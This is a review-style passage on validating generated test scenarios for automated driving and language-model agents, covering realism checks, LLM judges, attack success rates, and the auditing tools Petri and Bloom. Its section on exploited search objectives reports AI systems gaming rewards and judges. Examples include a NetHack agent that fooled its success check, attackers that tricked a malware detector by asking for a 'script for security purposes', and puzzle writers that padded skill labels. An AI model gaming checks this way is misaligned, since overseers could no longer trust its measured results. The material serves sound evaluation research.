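Ordinary code can check whether a scenario is possible. It calculates each vehicle's acceleration from its speeds at successive time steps and rejects the scenario if no vehicle could accelerate that fast. At twenty steps per second, a car that jumps from 0 to 100 miles per hour in one step accelerates at about 90 times the force of gravity. Code can also reject scenarios in which two vehicles start in the same place or pass through each other.

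The limits need some care, because a tyre has to share its grip between braking and turning. If $a_x$ is the acceleration along the road, $a_y$ the sideways acceleration, $\mu$ the friction of the road and $g$ gravity, then

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g$$

On a dry road with $\mu = 0.8$, friction limits a car's total acceleration to 7.8 metres per second squared. A car that brakes at 6 while accelerating sideways at 6 in a turn stays below that limit in each direction, but its total acceleration would be 8.5.

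LD-Scene shows how such measures work in practice. GPT-4o turns a request, such as a collision during overtaking, into a function that scores simulated motion. A diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into vehicle paths, has learned from recorded traffic in Boston and Singapore. The function steers its output so that one vehicle hits the tested car, and other terms penalise vehicles for leaving the road or hitting anyone else. Peng and colleagues compared it with two earlier generators:

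| | AdvSim | Strive | LD-Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking vehicle hits the tested car | 24.7% | 22.7% | 40.8% |
| Attacking vehicle leaves the road | 15.6% | 18.9% | 12.5% |
| Other vehicles leave the road | 14.9% | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| Attacking vehicle hits another vehicle | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Peng and colleagues report a high level of realism for LD-Scene, but it does best on only one of the three realism measures in the table and worst on the other two. The attack does not seem to be the main reason vehicles leave the road, because the other vehicles still did so in 20.2% of cases when the researchers removed all guidance from the diffusion model. Either the model generates bad driving or the measure counts some ordinary driving, such as pulling over to park. Applying the measure to the recorded traffic would help show which.

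Stronger attacks made the scenarios somewhat less realistic. The share of attacking vehicles that left the road rose from 10.8% at the weakest of three settings to 14.5% at the strongest. Yet the strongest setting produced no more collisions with the tested car than the middle one (39.3% against 40.8%).

Peng and colleagues also treat lower acceleration among the other vehicles as more realistic. Scenarios in which those vehicles stayed parked would therefore score best, and hard braking would lower the score even though real drivers sometimes brake hard. A better check would compare the whole range of accelerations with the range in recorded traffic.

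### Comparison with crash records

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, counts 109 studies that examine the realism of scenarios or road users. Fifty of them concern simulated traffic, and only 13 concern the validity of crash scenarios. *Synthetic vs. Real* compares 1,049 simulated collisions from DeepScenario, a public dataset, with 282 reports of real collisions, filed in California by companies testing automated vehicles. DeepScenario's collisions come from random, greedy and reinforcement-learning search on a map of San Francisco, without a language model.

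| | California reports | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Side-swipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

DeepScenario is clearly not representative, but the weather figures mostly reflect its design, because it tried sunny and rainy weather equally often. The figures may also indicate a problem with the simulator. If half the runs and half the collisions happened in rain, rain hardly affected the chance of a crash, perhaps because the simulated road was not slippery enough. DeepScenario's first author acknowledged in an interview that the simulator's weather was noticeably unlike reality.

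The California reports aren't a neutral standard either. In 2023 it rained on 18.6% of days in San Francisco, but only 5.0% of the reported collisions happened in rain. Companies may have tested less in bad weather, and a day with one short shower counts as rainy.

A second analysis found the opposite, that the two sets are similar. It turned each collision into a list of 32 zeros and ones, one for each option under weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type. After removing duplicates and compressing the lists, it measured the straight-line distances between them. Of DeepScenario's 24 distinct collisions, 17 exactly matched a California report. The DeepScenario collision farthest from any California report was 1.07 from the nearest one, which is less than the 1.40 between the most isolated California report and its nearest neighbor in the California set.

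This result is much weaker than it sounds. Before compression, two collisions that differ in a single attribute are $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, apart, so the standard for "similar" is roughly one differing attribute out of five. DeepScenario's two weather conditions, two lighting conditions and six collision types allow 24 combinations, and its collisions include all of them. Any other set that included all 24 would get the same result, however its vehicles moved. If a car materialised beside the tested car on a clear day and hit its side, the collision would match a real one exactly on this measure. The measure therefore can't show that a scenario is possible, and it can't show that a set is representative because duplicates are removed.

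Some simulated crashes, including those with pedestrians in the rain, had no counterpart in the 282 California reports. They could still be realistic, because a type of crash that accounts for one in 200 real collisions has a 24% chance of not appearing in a set of 282 reports.

The same comparison would work for scenarios from a language model. However, a generator that starts from crash records, like Parashar and Fan's, will tend to match the records' categories by design, so its developers would need to compare details that the generator had to make up, such as speeds and distances.

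### Ratings by people

*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who test automated vehicles, in which 76.19% of responses called scenarios generated by language models inaccurate because they broke the laws of physics or contradicted themselves. The paper's examples include traffic lights that change unpredictably and a car that stops at a junction while the text says it is still moving. One respondent wrote that "repeated modifications and confirmations" were necessary to get a satisfactory scenario.

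The 76% cannot refer to all 100 survey participants. It fits 16 out of 21 responses, and the reported 81.25% of complainants who were researchers fits 13 out of 16. The 76% describes people's opinions about their tools, not the share of generated scenarios that are inaccurate. A tester who has seen one car accelerate impossibly might make the same complaint as one who sees it every day.

Rating specific scenarios gives more direct evidence. In *From Particles to Perils* (2026), 30 experienced drivers watched 12 videos of simulated safety violations and rated the paths of the surrounding vehicles on a five-point scale. They had to give a reason for any rating below neutral. Asking about the paths is better than asking whether a video "looks realistic", since a viewer might judge that by the graphics. But 12 videos is a small sample. Even if all 12 were realistic, up to 22% of the full set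 could plausibly be unrealistic, and recruiting more drivers would not reduce that uncertainty.

The largest human check of generated tests here concerns images. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used three types of image generator to produce pictures that an image classifier would get wrong. They then asked 364 people what the pictures showed. A picture counted as valid if both of its assessors recognised something from the intended domain, such as a handwritten digit. It kept its label if it still showed the intended object. These are some of the results for diffusion models:

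| Task and size of changes | Classifier errors | Valid | Valid, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small | 44 | 20 | 6 |
| House numbers, large | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs, large | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Pizza, large | 73 | 73 | 63 |

For house numbers, 91 of the 95 apparent failures were doubtful. In some, the picture had turned into a different digit, so the classifier may well have been right. Across all generators and tasks, the share of valid pictures ranged from 23% to 100%. These percentages may be slightly too low, because the total includes pictures on which the two assessors disagreed.

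The image generators are old and have little in common with a language model that writes traffic scenarios. The design still suits driving tests, because Maryam and colleagues checked the failures instead of a sample of everything generated. A search for failures may favour unrealistic inputs, in which case a random sample of all scenarios would make the failures look more realistic than they are.

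### Language models as judges of realism

People judge realism slowly, so some researchers have asked language models to do it instead. *Reality Bites* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test. It used 64 scenarios from DeepScenario, each with the tested car and one other vehicle, and described the vehicles' positions and speeds as text at half-second intervals. Raising or lowering one of the other vehicle's four parameters by 1% produced 512 variants, eight per scenario. Each model judged every scenario ten times. GPT-3.5 called them realistic 79.5% of the time, Llama2-13B 65.7% and Mistral-7B 47.0%.

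To measure consistency, they compared each original with its variants. If a model calls the original realistic $a$ times out of ten and the variant $b$ times, its robustness score is

$$\frac{a+b}{2} + \min(a,b) - |a-b|$$

A model that always accepts both the original and the variant scores 20. One that always accepts the original but never the variant scores −5. One that always rejects both scores 0, although it is just as consistent as the model that scores 20.

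The score works this way because the researchers regarded all 576 scenarios as realistic, so a rejection always counted as an error. A program that always printed "realistic" would get a perfect score. The study therefore could not show whether the models would reject an unrealistic scenario, which is the purpose of a realism check. The robustness score measures only how the judge behaves, although *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes it as quantifying the realism of scenarios.

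The variants also differ more than "1%" suggests, because the change applies to map coordinates and so grows with the vehicle's distance from the map's origin. In the paper's example, the other vehicle's first coordinate is −273 metres, so a 1% change moves it 2.7 metres, most of the width of a lane. The team replayed every variant and considered all of them still realistic, but a judge could reasonably treat such a shift as a different situation.

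*A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models on the same scenarios. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 79.7% of them, Mistral Small 3.2 accepted 73.6%, and GPT-5 accepted 61.3%. GPT-5 also had the lowest robustness score, at 10.7. Its score varied by road, from 7.2 to 16.9.

On these numbers GPT-5 is a worse judge than GPT-3.5, but it may just be stricter. The label "realistic" is based on constraints in DeepScenario's generator, such as a safe distance around new objects, and on the team's own checks. DeepScenario's first author has acknowledged gaps between its simulator and reality, so some of GPT-5's rejections could be correct. Adding scenarios with known defects, such as a car that brakes twice as hard as its tyres allow, would show whether GPT-5 is a stricter judge or a worse one.

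### Blind spots that writer and judge share

A judge with a known weakness can still be useful if another judge makes up for it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested how far this works with 14 language models. The models judged model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, a task unrelated to driving. Human experts had labelled part of the feedback as valid or invalid. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid items.

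If the judges made unrelated mistakes, that 26% would imply that each caught about 9% of invalid items on average. At least four judges would then flag only about 3% of the invalid items, but at least four flagged 31%. So some errors are easy for many models to catch, while all of them miss others, and adding more judges of the same kind does little to catch those.

Suppose a model generates 1,000 driving scenarios, 200 of them unrealistic, and a judge accepts 96% of the realistic ones and rejects 25% of the unrealistic ones. The judge would pass 768 realistic scenarios and 150 unrealistic ones, so the unrealistic share would fall only from 20% to 16%. The best voting rule Jain and colleagues found, which rejects every scenario that at least four of the 14 judges flag, would lower it to 15%.

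The problem is probably worse when the same model writes and judges the scenarios. If a model underestimates the stopping distance of a loaded lorry, it may write a scenario in which the lorry stops too soon, and then approve the scenario because of the same error. The model may also reject a real but unusual event because its training data contains few similar ones.

Using a judge from another developer does not fully solve this, because the 14 judges that all missed the same 26% came from several developers. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) generated hazard scenarios for household robots with DeepSeek-V3.2 and had Gemini 3 Pro judge them. Gemini and human reviewers both preferred the paper's method to simpler ways of prompting the model. Their agreement supports the ranking but doesn't show how good the scenarios are, because a judge that overrated every method equally would produce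 the same ranking.

A language-model judge can be harsher than a human expert. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a judge scored 180 outputs an average of 0.79 points lower than a human expert did, and 1.44 points lower on the outputs the judge considered worst. The expert could see the judge's scores, which probably narrowed the gap. With only one expert, we can't tell whether the judge or the expert was wrong. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's bias on the specific task.

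### What human spot checks can repair

To measure that bias, people label a sample and compare their labels with the judge's. Jain and colleagues use the relation

$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

where $P$ is the share of items the judge accepts, $g$ the share that are really valid, $v^+$ the share of valid items it accepts and $v^-$ the share of invalid items it catches. If a judge accepts 90% of scenarios, with $v^+ = 0.96$ and $v^- = 0.25$, then $g$ is $0.15/0.21$, or 71%.

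A small sample is not enough for this correction. Suppose the people find 40 unrealistic scenarios and the judge detected ten of them. The judge's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 41%, so the share of realistic scenarios could be anywhere from about 31% to 84%. With five fully labelled sets of feedback, Jain and colleagues reduced the largest error in their estimates to 1.2 percentage points, but labelling the output of five models took about 200 hours.

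The correction also doesn't identify which scenarios make up the 29% that are unrealistic, so a developer still has to look at any particular failure before relying on it. And the correction is valid only if the judge's error rates stay the same for a new generator, which may write a different kind of unrealistic scenario.

The choice of sample also matters. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, two annotators reviewed ten scenarios from each of 16 risk categories, so every category was checked. But all of these scenarios had already passed an automatic filter. Reviewers also have to examine rejected scenarios to find out whether a filter discards rare but realistic events.

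A person watching a video of a scenario may not notice that a car brakes slightly harder than its tyres allow, but code can detect this immediately. Developers can therefore use code to check physical limits and have people judge whether a driver might behave as the scenario shows, starting with the failures the developers intend to act on.

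## How search objectives are exploited

The rules and judges that decide whether a failure is realistic, or whether the tested system was at fault, all make some mistakes. On randomly chosen scenarios, they make mistakes about as often as their measured error rate suggests. A search makes mistakes more common among the scenarios it keeps, because it selects for high scores, and a scenario can score highly either by exposing a weakness in the tested system or by triggering a scoring mistake.

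### Why the best scores contain the largest errors

Suppose each scenario has a true value $V$, meaning how serious a weakness it exposes. The search sees only a score $S = V + E$, where the error $E$ averages zero. Picking the highest score favours scenarios in which both parts are large. If $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$, the expected error of a scenario with score $S$ is

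$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,(S - \bar{S})$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average score. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so on average half of a winner's lead over the average scenario is error.

A larger search leaves that share unchanged but increases the amount. With equal variances, and in units of the standard deviation of the true value, the averages are:

| Random candidates | Winner's score above average | Part that is error |
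|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The winner's true value also grows, so under these assumptions a longer search still finds better scenarios, and the tester only has to discount their scores. But a longer search can give a worse result if a few scenarios have enormous errors. Suppose one scenario in 1,000 triggers a simulator fault that gives the maximum score whatever the tested car does. A search of 100 random candidates has a 10% chance of including such a scenario, and a search of 3,000 has a 95% chance. If the search includes one, that scenario wins, and a smaller search would probably have produced a more useful result.

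Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, use an older classification that calls steady inflation "regressional" and the breakdown at extreme scores "extremal". They caution that an inflated score alone does not identify its cause. Rerunning the top-scoring scenario with new random seeds helps a little. A score that came from luck in the simulated traffic will fall, but a fault in the collision detector may well recur every time.

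Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning also build on their earlier successes, so once they have found an error they tend to produce more scenarios that contain it. A stronger search can reach errors that weaker ones missed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a particular character several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. Its reward came partly from a language model's judgments of what looked like progress. The agent passed the success check 40% of the time, which no earlier method had managed, but it never left the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change appearance at random, and waited until one next to it looked like the right character, which the check accepted.

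The NetHack agent and several others among the 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected were learning games rather than testing another system. Most of the accounts come directly from the researchers involved. The accounts show that these exploits happen, but a collection of surprising cases cannot show how often they happen.

### Crashes that satisfy the objective

The easiest way to raise a collision count is to drive other cars into the tested one. *RCG* (2025) criticises two earlier generators, CAT and SEAL, neither of which uses a language model, for prioritising closeness to a collision so heavily that the other vehicles often behave unrealistically. Xiao and colleagues tried a simple rule that plots a curve to intercept the tested car, and it produced physically infeasible motion more often than the other methods they compared.

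A search can also choose starting positions that make a crash unavoidable, such as a slower car 5 metres ahead of one travelling at motorway speed. Language models can also write impossible tests without any search. When GPT-4o had to write tasks that an agent would probably fail, as described earlier, most of the lava grids that the agent failed probably had no safe route.

A task generator can also exploit a reward that compares two agents. PAIRED, which uses no language model, rewards its generator for the difference between two agents' scores, so an impossible task, which both agents fail, should earn little reward. In a robotics experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, the generator could apply forces to the robot's joints while an agent was trying to move. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the agent it was supposed to defeat, which widened the score gap without producing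 a fair test. The researchers did not establish how the generator distinguished the two agents.

An objective can mislead even when every crash is genuine. Do and colleagues warn that scores give little guidance when nearly every scenario fails or almost none does. They also point out that many different scenarios can produce the same loss, the number their kind of search is designed to increase, so the objective does not steer a search that has found one weakness toward others.

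Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *MoDitector*. They ran two existing search methods, neither of which uses a language model, on the driving system Pylot for six hours each. They checked which part of Pylot had made errors before each failure: perception, which detects objects; prediction, which estimates where they will go; planning, which chooses a path; or control, which turns the path into steering and braking.

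| Search method | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Control | No single part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVFuzzer | 9 | 17 | 23 | 2 | 47 |
| BehAVExplor | 6 | 57 | 9 | 3 | 190 |

BehAVExplor found 265 failures and AVFuzzer only 98, but AVFuzzer found more failures that clearly belonged to perception and more that clearly belonged to planning. Wang and colleagues suggest that such searches tend to find failures in a system's weakest part. That can't be the full explanation, because the two methods tended to find failures in different parts of the same system.

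### Faults in the simulator

In a hide-and-seek experiment without language models, two teams of agents learned to play in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers used the ramps to climb over walls. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders then learned to remove a ramp from the game by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, which sent it through the wall. The seekers learned to "surf" on top of a box, which was possible because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

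A scenario search could exploit similar faults against a tested car. If two vehicles overlap at the start, the collision detector may report a crash in the first time step, which would look like a very fast success. A tester can easily catch this by checking the starting positions. Subtler faults, such as a patch of road with too little grip, leave a record that looks like ordinary bad driving.

Neural simulators, which learn to imitate a world from recordings, have less predictable faults. In another of the collected cases, an agent trained inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom found a way to move that stopped the monsters from ever firing, which does not work in the real game. The imitation was inaccurate in situations unlike those in its training data, and training for a high score led the agent into those situations.

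### Oracles that accept the wrong thing

Rainbow Teaming uses language models to search for prompts that make another language model give unsafe answers. In its first version, an evolutionary search altered prompts and kept those whose answers a classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. Some of the altered prompts were so unlike ordinary text that the classifier misclassified safe answers as unsafe. The saved prompts came to consist largely of ones that did not make the tested model answer unsafely. Its developers switched to a judge that compares answers instead of scoring each one, which, according to Dharna and colleagues, was harder to exploit.

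Simple rules can also be exploited. Padmakumar and colleagues first trained a language model to write attacks for one goal at a time, with a single detector supplying the reward. For the goal of getting another model to write malware, the detector checked only whether the answer contained code, because deciding whether code is malicious is much harder. The attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes". Most models will write one, and the detector counted the script as malware.

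### Diversity that isn't there

The number of distinct failures can also be exploited. A generator can raise a plain count by repeating one failure with small changes, and rewards for success tend to narrow its output anyway. In one documented case, false labels made a language model's output look more varied than it was. ACES generates programming puzzles and tries to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills. One language model writes each puzzle, and another reads it and labels the skills it requires. When the archive started with only three puzzles, the writer began adding comments that listed many skills as required, although the code was a simple, unrelated script. The labeller copied these lists, so most of the archive appeared full.

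The developers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. A driving test has the same weakness if a judge labels a scenario from its description, since a model can write a comment such as "pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry" whether or not the scenario contains one. The blind labelling described earlier for coverage avoids the problem.

A generator can also score well on diversity by producing invalid failures. Xiao and colleagues tested a simpler version of their generator, and its severity-diversity score, which measures how evenly the collisions spread over three levels of difficulty, was almost the same as the full version's. After they removed every scenario that broke a limit on motion, 25% of the simpler version's attributable collisions remained, compared with 97% for the full version.

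### Success rates and the number of attempts

In red teaming, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack got the tested model to comply. A scenario generator's collision rate is the same kind of measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates can be compared only if both studies estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately.

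In one published comparison they examine, a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and its competitor GCG scored 31%. GCG got one answer per request. Generation Exploitation got 392, from 49 combinations of settings with eight answers each, and a classifier picked the most promising one. If each answer has a 1% chance of complying, the chance that at least one of 392 does is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$$

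so the method's lead may come largely from the number of attempts. Repetition alone is surprisingly effective. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a high setting for randomness, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised attacks on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little.

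A driving generator gains the same advantage if it runs each scenario many times with different random traffic and counts the scenario as a success if any run ends in a crash. Both ways of counting are valid. A developer may want to know whether a failure can happen at all, but should not compare the resulting success rate with one from single runs.

The test items also have to actually be harmful. Some of the 160 requests asked for things like tips on using dating apps. Among ten requests about politics, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break the policy the test was based on. Like an unavoidable collision, complying with the other nine is little evidence that a model is unsafe.

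### What judge errors do to the rate

Even with one attempt each, the reported success rate depends on the judge. As with judges of realism, the rate includes the real successes that the judge detects and the failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, where half of all attacks succeed against each. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but attacks appear to succeed 60% of the time against the first and 46% against the second. This happens if the judge detects 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failed attacks on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in its errors.

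Repeated attempts make false positives much worse. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has about a 98% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 392 such answers. An attack can therefore approach a perfect score against a model that never complies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows something like this in practice. It covers five attacks on four open models and includes human labels for 6,642 answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, the human labellers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement). One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the five attacks, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. Human labellers did not consistently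 rate answers as more harmful when the attacks were optimised further.

Four other judges were right little more than half the time on a balanced set of these answers. The paper's comparison with a coin flip is fair for answers that one judge has already accepted, rightly or wrongly, which are the ones a search keeps. The comparison does not apply to a random sample, where many answers would be plain refusals.

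The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This suits a test that stops at the first flagged answer, but collecting more flagged answers gives better evidence. If each has a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of five independent flagged answers is harmful is 71%. The chance is lower if the judge makes the same mistake on every answer to a given request.

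The text shown to the judge also affects its verdicts. In *SoK* (2025), one judge assessed the same saved answers twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the disguised version that the attack had sent. The two sets of verdicts differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

Judges are more accurate when success has an observable effect. The judges in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) count an attack on an AI agent as successful only if it had a specific effect, so an agent merely reading a malicious instruction does not count. People reviewed equal numbers of reported successes and failures, and agreed with the judges in 94% of cases at one stage and 98% at another. Because every error was a false success and reported successes made up half of each sample, 12% of the reported successes were wrong at the first of these stages and 4% at the second.

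### A ranking that flips

Suppose a team compares two scenario generators over 100 runs each. Generator A causes 90 crashes, of which 40% are valid under the team's criterion. Generator B causes 60, of which 80% are valid.

| | Crashes | Valid share | Valid crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 90 | 40% | 36 |
| Generator B | 60 | 80% | 48 |

A leads B by 30 crashes, but B leads by 12 when the team counts only valid crashes. The choice of measure also affects how the team develops A. If a new prompt raises A's crashes to 95 but lowers the valid share to 35%, a search guided by crash count will keep the change, even though valid crashes have fallen to 33.

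The team needs to check a fair number of crashes to establish that B is better. If it audits ten crashes from each generator and finds four valid for A and eight for B, the true share of valid crashes could plausibly be from 12% to 74% for A and from 44% to 97% for B. A might have as many as 66 valid crashes and B as few as 27. Even if the team checks every crash and finds 36 valid ones for A and 48 for B in 100 runs each, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the generators were equally good. With 300 runs each, the same percentages would be convincing evidence that B is better.

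Changing the definition of an avoidable collision can reverse the ranking again. If a more lenient definition accepts 60% of A's crashes and 85% of B's, A leads 54 to 51.

### Rewarding only valid failures

One response is to put validity into the objective. *ScenePilot* (2026) trains the other vehicles with two signals at each step: the risk to the tested car, and whether a collision is still physically avoidable. It aims for situations where the tested car fails to avoid an avoidable collision. This is better than filtering afterwards, because the search doesn't use most of its runs on crashes that the filter would discard.

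But the search can then exploit the validity rule too. The stopping-room test from the section on fault wrongly counts a cut-in at 5 metres as avoidable, so a search rewarded under that test could produce almost nothing but such cut-ins. Penalties can also fail. In DYNASTO, the reward for a few steps of tailgating exceeds the penalty for an invalid crash.

Closing one loophole may only lead the search to another. In the first version of the hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no edge, and the hiders won by picking up a wall and running away with it forever. The ramp and box exploits appeared after the researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area.

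### Checks that the search never sees

A second oracle, kept out of the search, can show whether high scores depend on the first one's mistakes. Padmakumar and colleagues did something similar with their final attacker, which they had trained on a language-model judge's verdicts. On the training goals, scored by a larger judge, the attacker's measured success rate was 85%, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On new goals, scored by simple detectors, the rates were 29% and 21%. The gain fell from 51 percentage points to 8, but both the goals and the oracle had changed, so the drop does not measure how far the attacker had exploited its judge.

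The second oracle helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and language-model judges make many of the same mistakes as each other, as they did when assessing program feedback. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% on answers that all the other judges got wrong. A judge that reads descriptions would probably be better paired with code that measures acceleration than with another judge. Both will still miss a simulator fault if they rely on the same simulator's record, which is one reason to repeat failures in another simulator.

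A team also has to avoid using the hidden oracle to choose between versions of its generator. If it builds 20 versions and keeps the one with the best hidden score, it is searching against that oracle too, and the chosen version's score will again be partly error.

### Auditing the winners

People looking for exploits should start with the highest-scoring scenarios, because the largest errors are concentrated there. Reading 20 of them might have been enough to reveal the requests for an unspecified script. Those 20 will usually contain more errors than the rest, so estimating how many failures are valid overall requires a random sample of the reported failures instead. Finding missed failures requires a sample of the runs that passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labels only flagged answers, so it can't show how many harmful answers its first judge missed.

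Human auditors can also be fooled, especially if their verdicts guide the search. In an experiment without language models, people watched videos of a robot hand and picked the ones in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. For a driving scenario, an auditor who can see the recorded speeds and distances is less likely to be fooled than one who sees only a video from a single angle.

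### Several objectives at once

A scenario that exploits one measure may do badly on another. After their trouble with single detectors, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on 15 goals together. For each goal, a language model wrote five yes-or-no questions that a judge used to decide whether an attack had worked. They found no significant examples of reward exploitation, and suggest that detailed prompts and varied rewards based on the judge's answers prevented it.

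This is encouraging, but they changed the number of goals, the prompts and the type of reward together, so any of the three could be responsible. They also looked for exploits by reading examples. Reading makes it easy to spot a request for an unspecified script, but it can miss an answer whose wording misleads the judge, because that looks much like a real success. The varied rewards may therefore have removed the crude exploits and left subtler ones.

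Combining objectives creates other problems. If the search adds the scores together, a very high score on one objective can make up for a failure on another, so a scenario with a severe crash may score well even if it includes an impossible manoeuvre. Setting a minimum requirement for each objective avoids this, but the search can then exploit whichever requirement is easiest to satisfy falsely. Padmakumar and colleagues also tried adding a reward for diversity, which sometimes improved both the variety and the success of the attacks on new goals. However, it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

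Wang and colleagues' method rewards errors in one chosen part of the driving system and penalises errors in the others. It found about 217 failures that belonged to a single part, while the best competing method found 79. That is a large improvement for a developer who wants to know what to repair. But the competing methods don't search for single-part failures, and the count uses the method's own definitions of an error, so a mistake in those definitions would also raise the method's score.

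### Reporting every run

If a generator tries 1,000 scenarios, causes 90 crashes and reports only the 100 most dangerous runs, its collision rate appears to be 90% when it is actually 9%. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know how many scenarios the generator wrote, how many failed to run, how many the validity rule discarded, and how many attempts each request received. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend stating exactly what the rate is meant to measure, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each tested system and each attack.

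Many red-teaming papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Researchers usually can't correct such a rate later unless the original team kept detailed records. Records of discarded runs are particularly useful when the validity rule is in doubt, because another team can apply its own rule to those runs and see whether the ranking changes.

Full records do not prevent exploitation, and someone still has to examine them. Records that seem complete may also omit some attempts. A language model with a repair loop can write and reject several drafts before anything reaches the simulator, and a team that logs only simulator runs will not count those drafts.

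## Generated scenarios for testing language-model agents

When the system under test is a language model, the generator writes the scenario while the test is running. One language model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up everything the tested model, or target, sees, such as emails, files and command results. The target replies and takes actions, and a third model, the judge, scores the transcript. The auditor is both generator and simulator, and the judge is the oracle. These tests can run for dozens of turns, whereas STELLAR-D, the diversity-seeking tester described earlier, evaluates one reply to each request.

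### Petri: exploring what a model might do

The AI company Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, in October 2025. A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a short description of what to try. An example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* has the auditor play a user near the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support the user's destructive plans.

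The auditor plans the conversation, writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), invents tools and sends the first message. Whenever the target uses a tool, the auditor writes the result. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another. The judge then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers read the transcripts with the worst scores.

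In a pilot of Petri, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5, but Anthropic warned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral.

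Going back and trying again helps the auditor explore, but it makes frequencies hard to interpret. The auditor chooses each approach after seeing the last one fail, so a bad act on the fourth approach shows that the act is possible, but not that a user would encounter it one time in four.

### Bloom: measuring how often

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a companion tool for measuring how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The researcher describes the behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, in a configuration file and can add example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages:

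1. Understanding: a model reads the description and works out what the behaviour would look like and why it matters.
2. Ideation: a model writes the scenarios, each with a simulated user, a system prompt, an environment and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
3. Rollout: a model plays out the scenarios in parallel, simulating the user and the tools. Each conversation stops when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
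4. Judgment: a model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured it for four behaviours on 16 models, using three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of behaviour and model.

Nobody knows the true rate of these behaviours, so Bloom was tested on models with known quirks. A model was instructed to show a trait, such as flattery, and compared with the same model without the instruction. The instruction was hidden from the auditor and the judge. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to show about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong, consistent traits, but a trait that appears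 in one conversation in a thousand would be much harder to detect.

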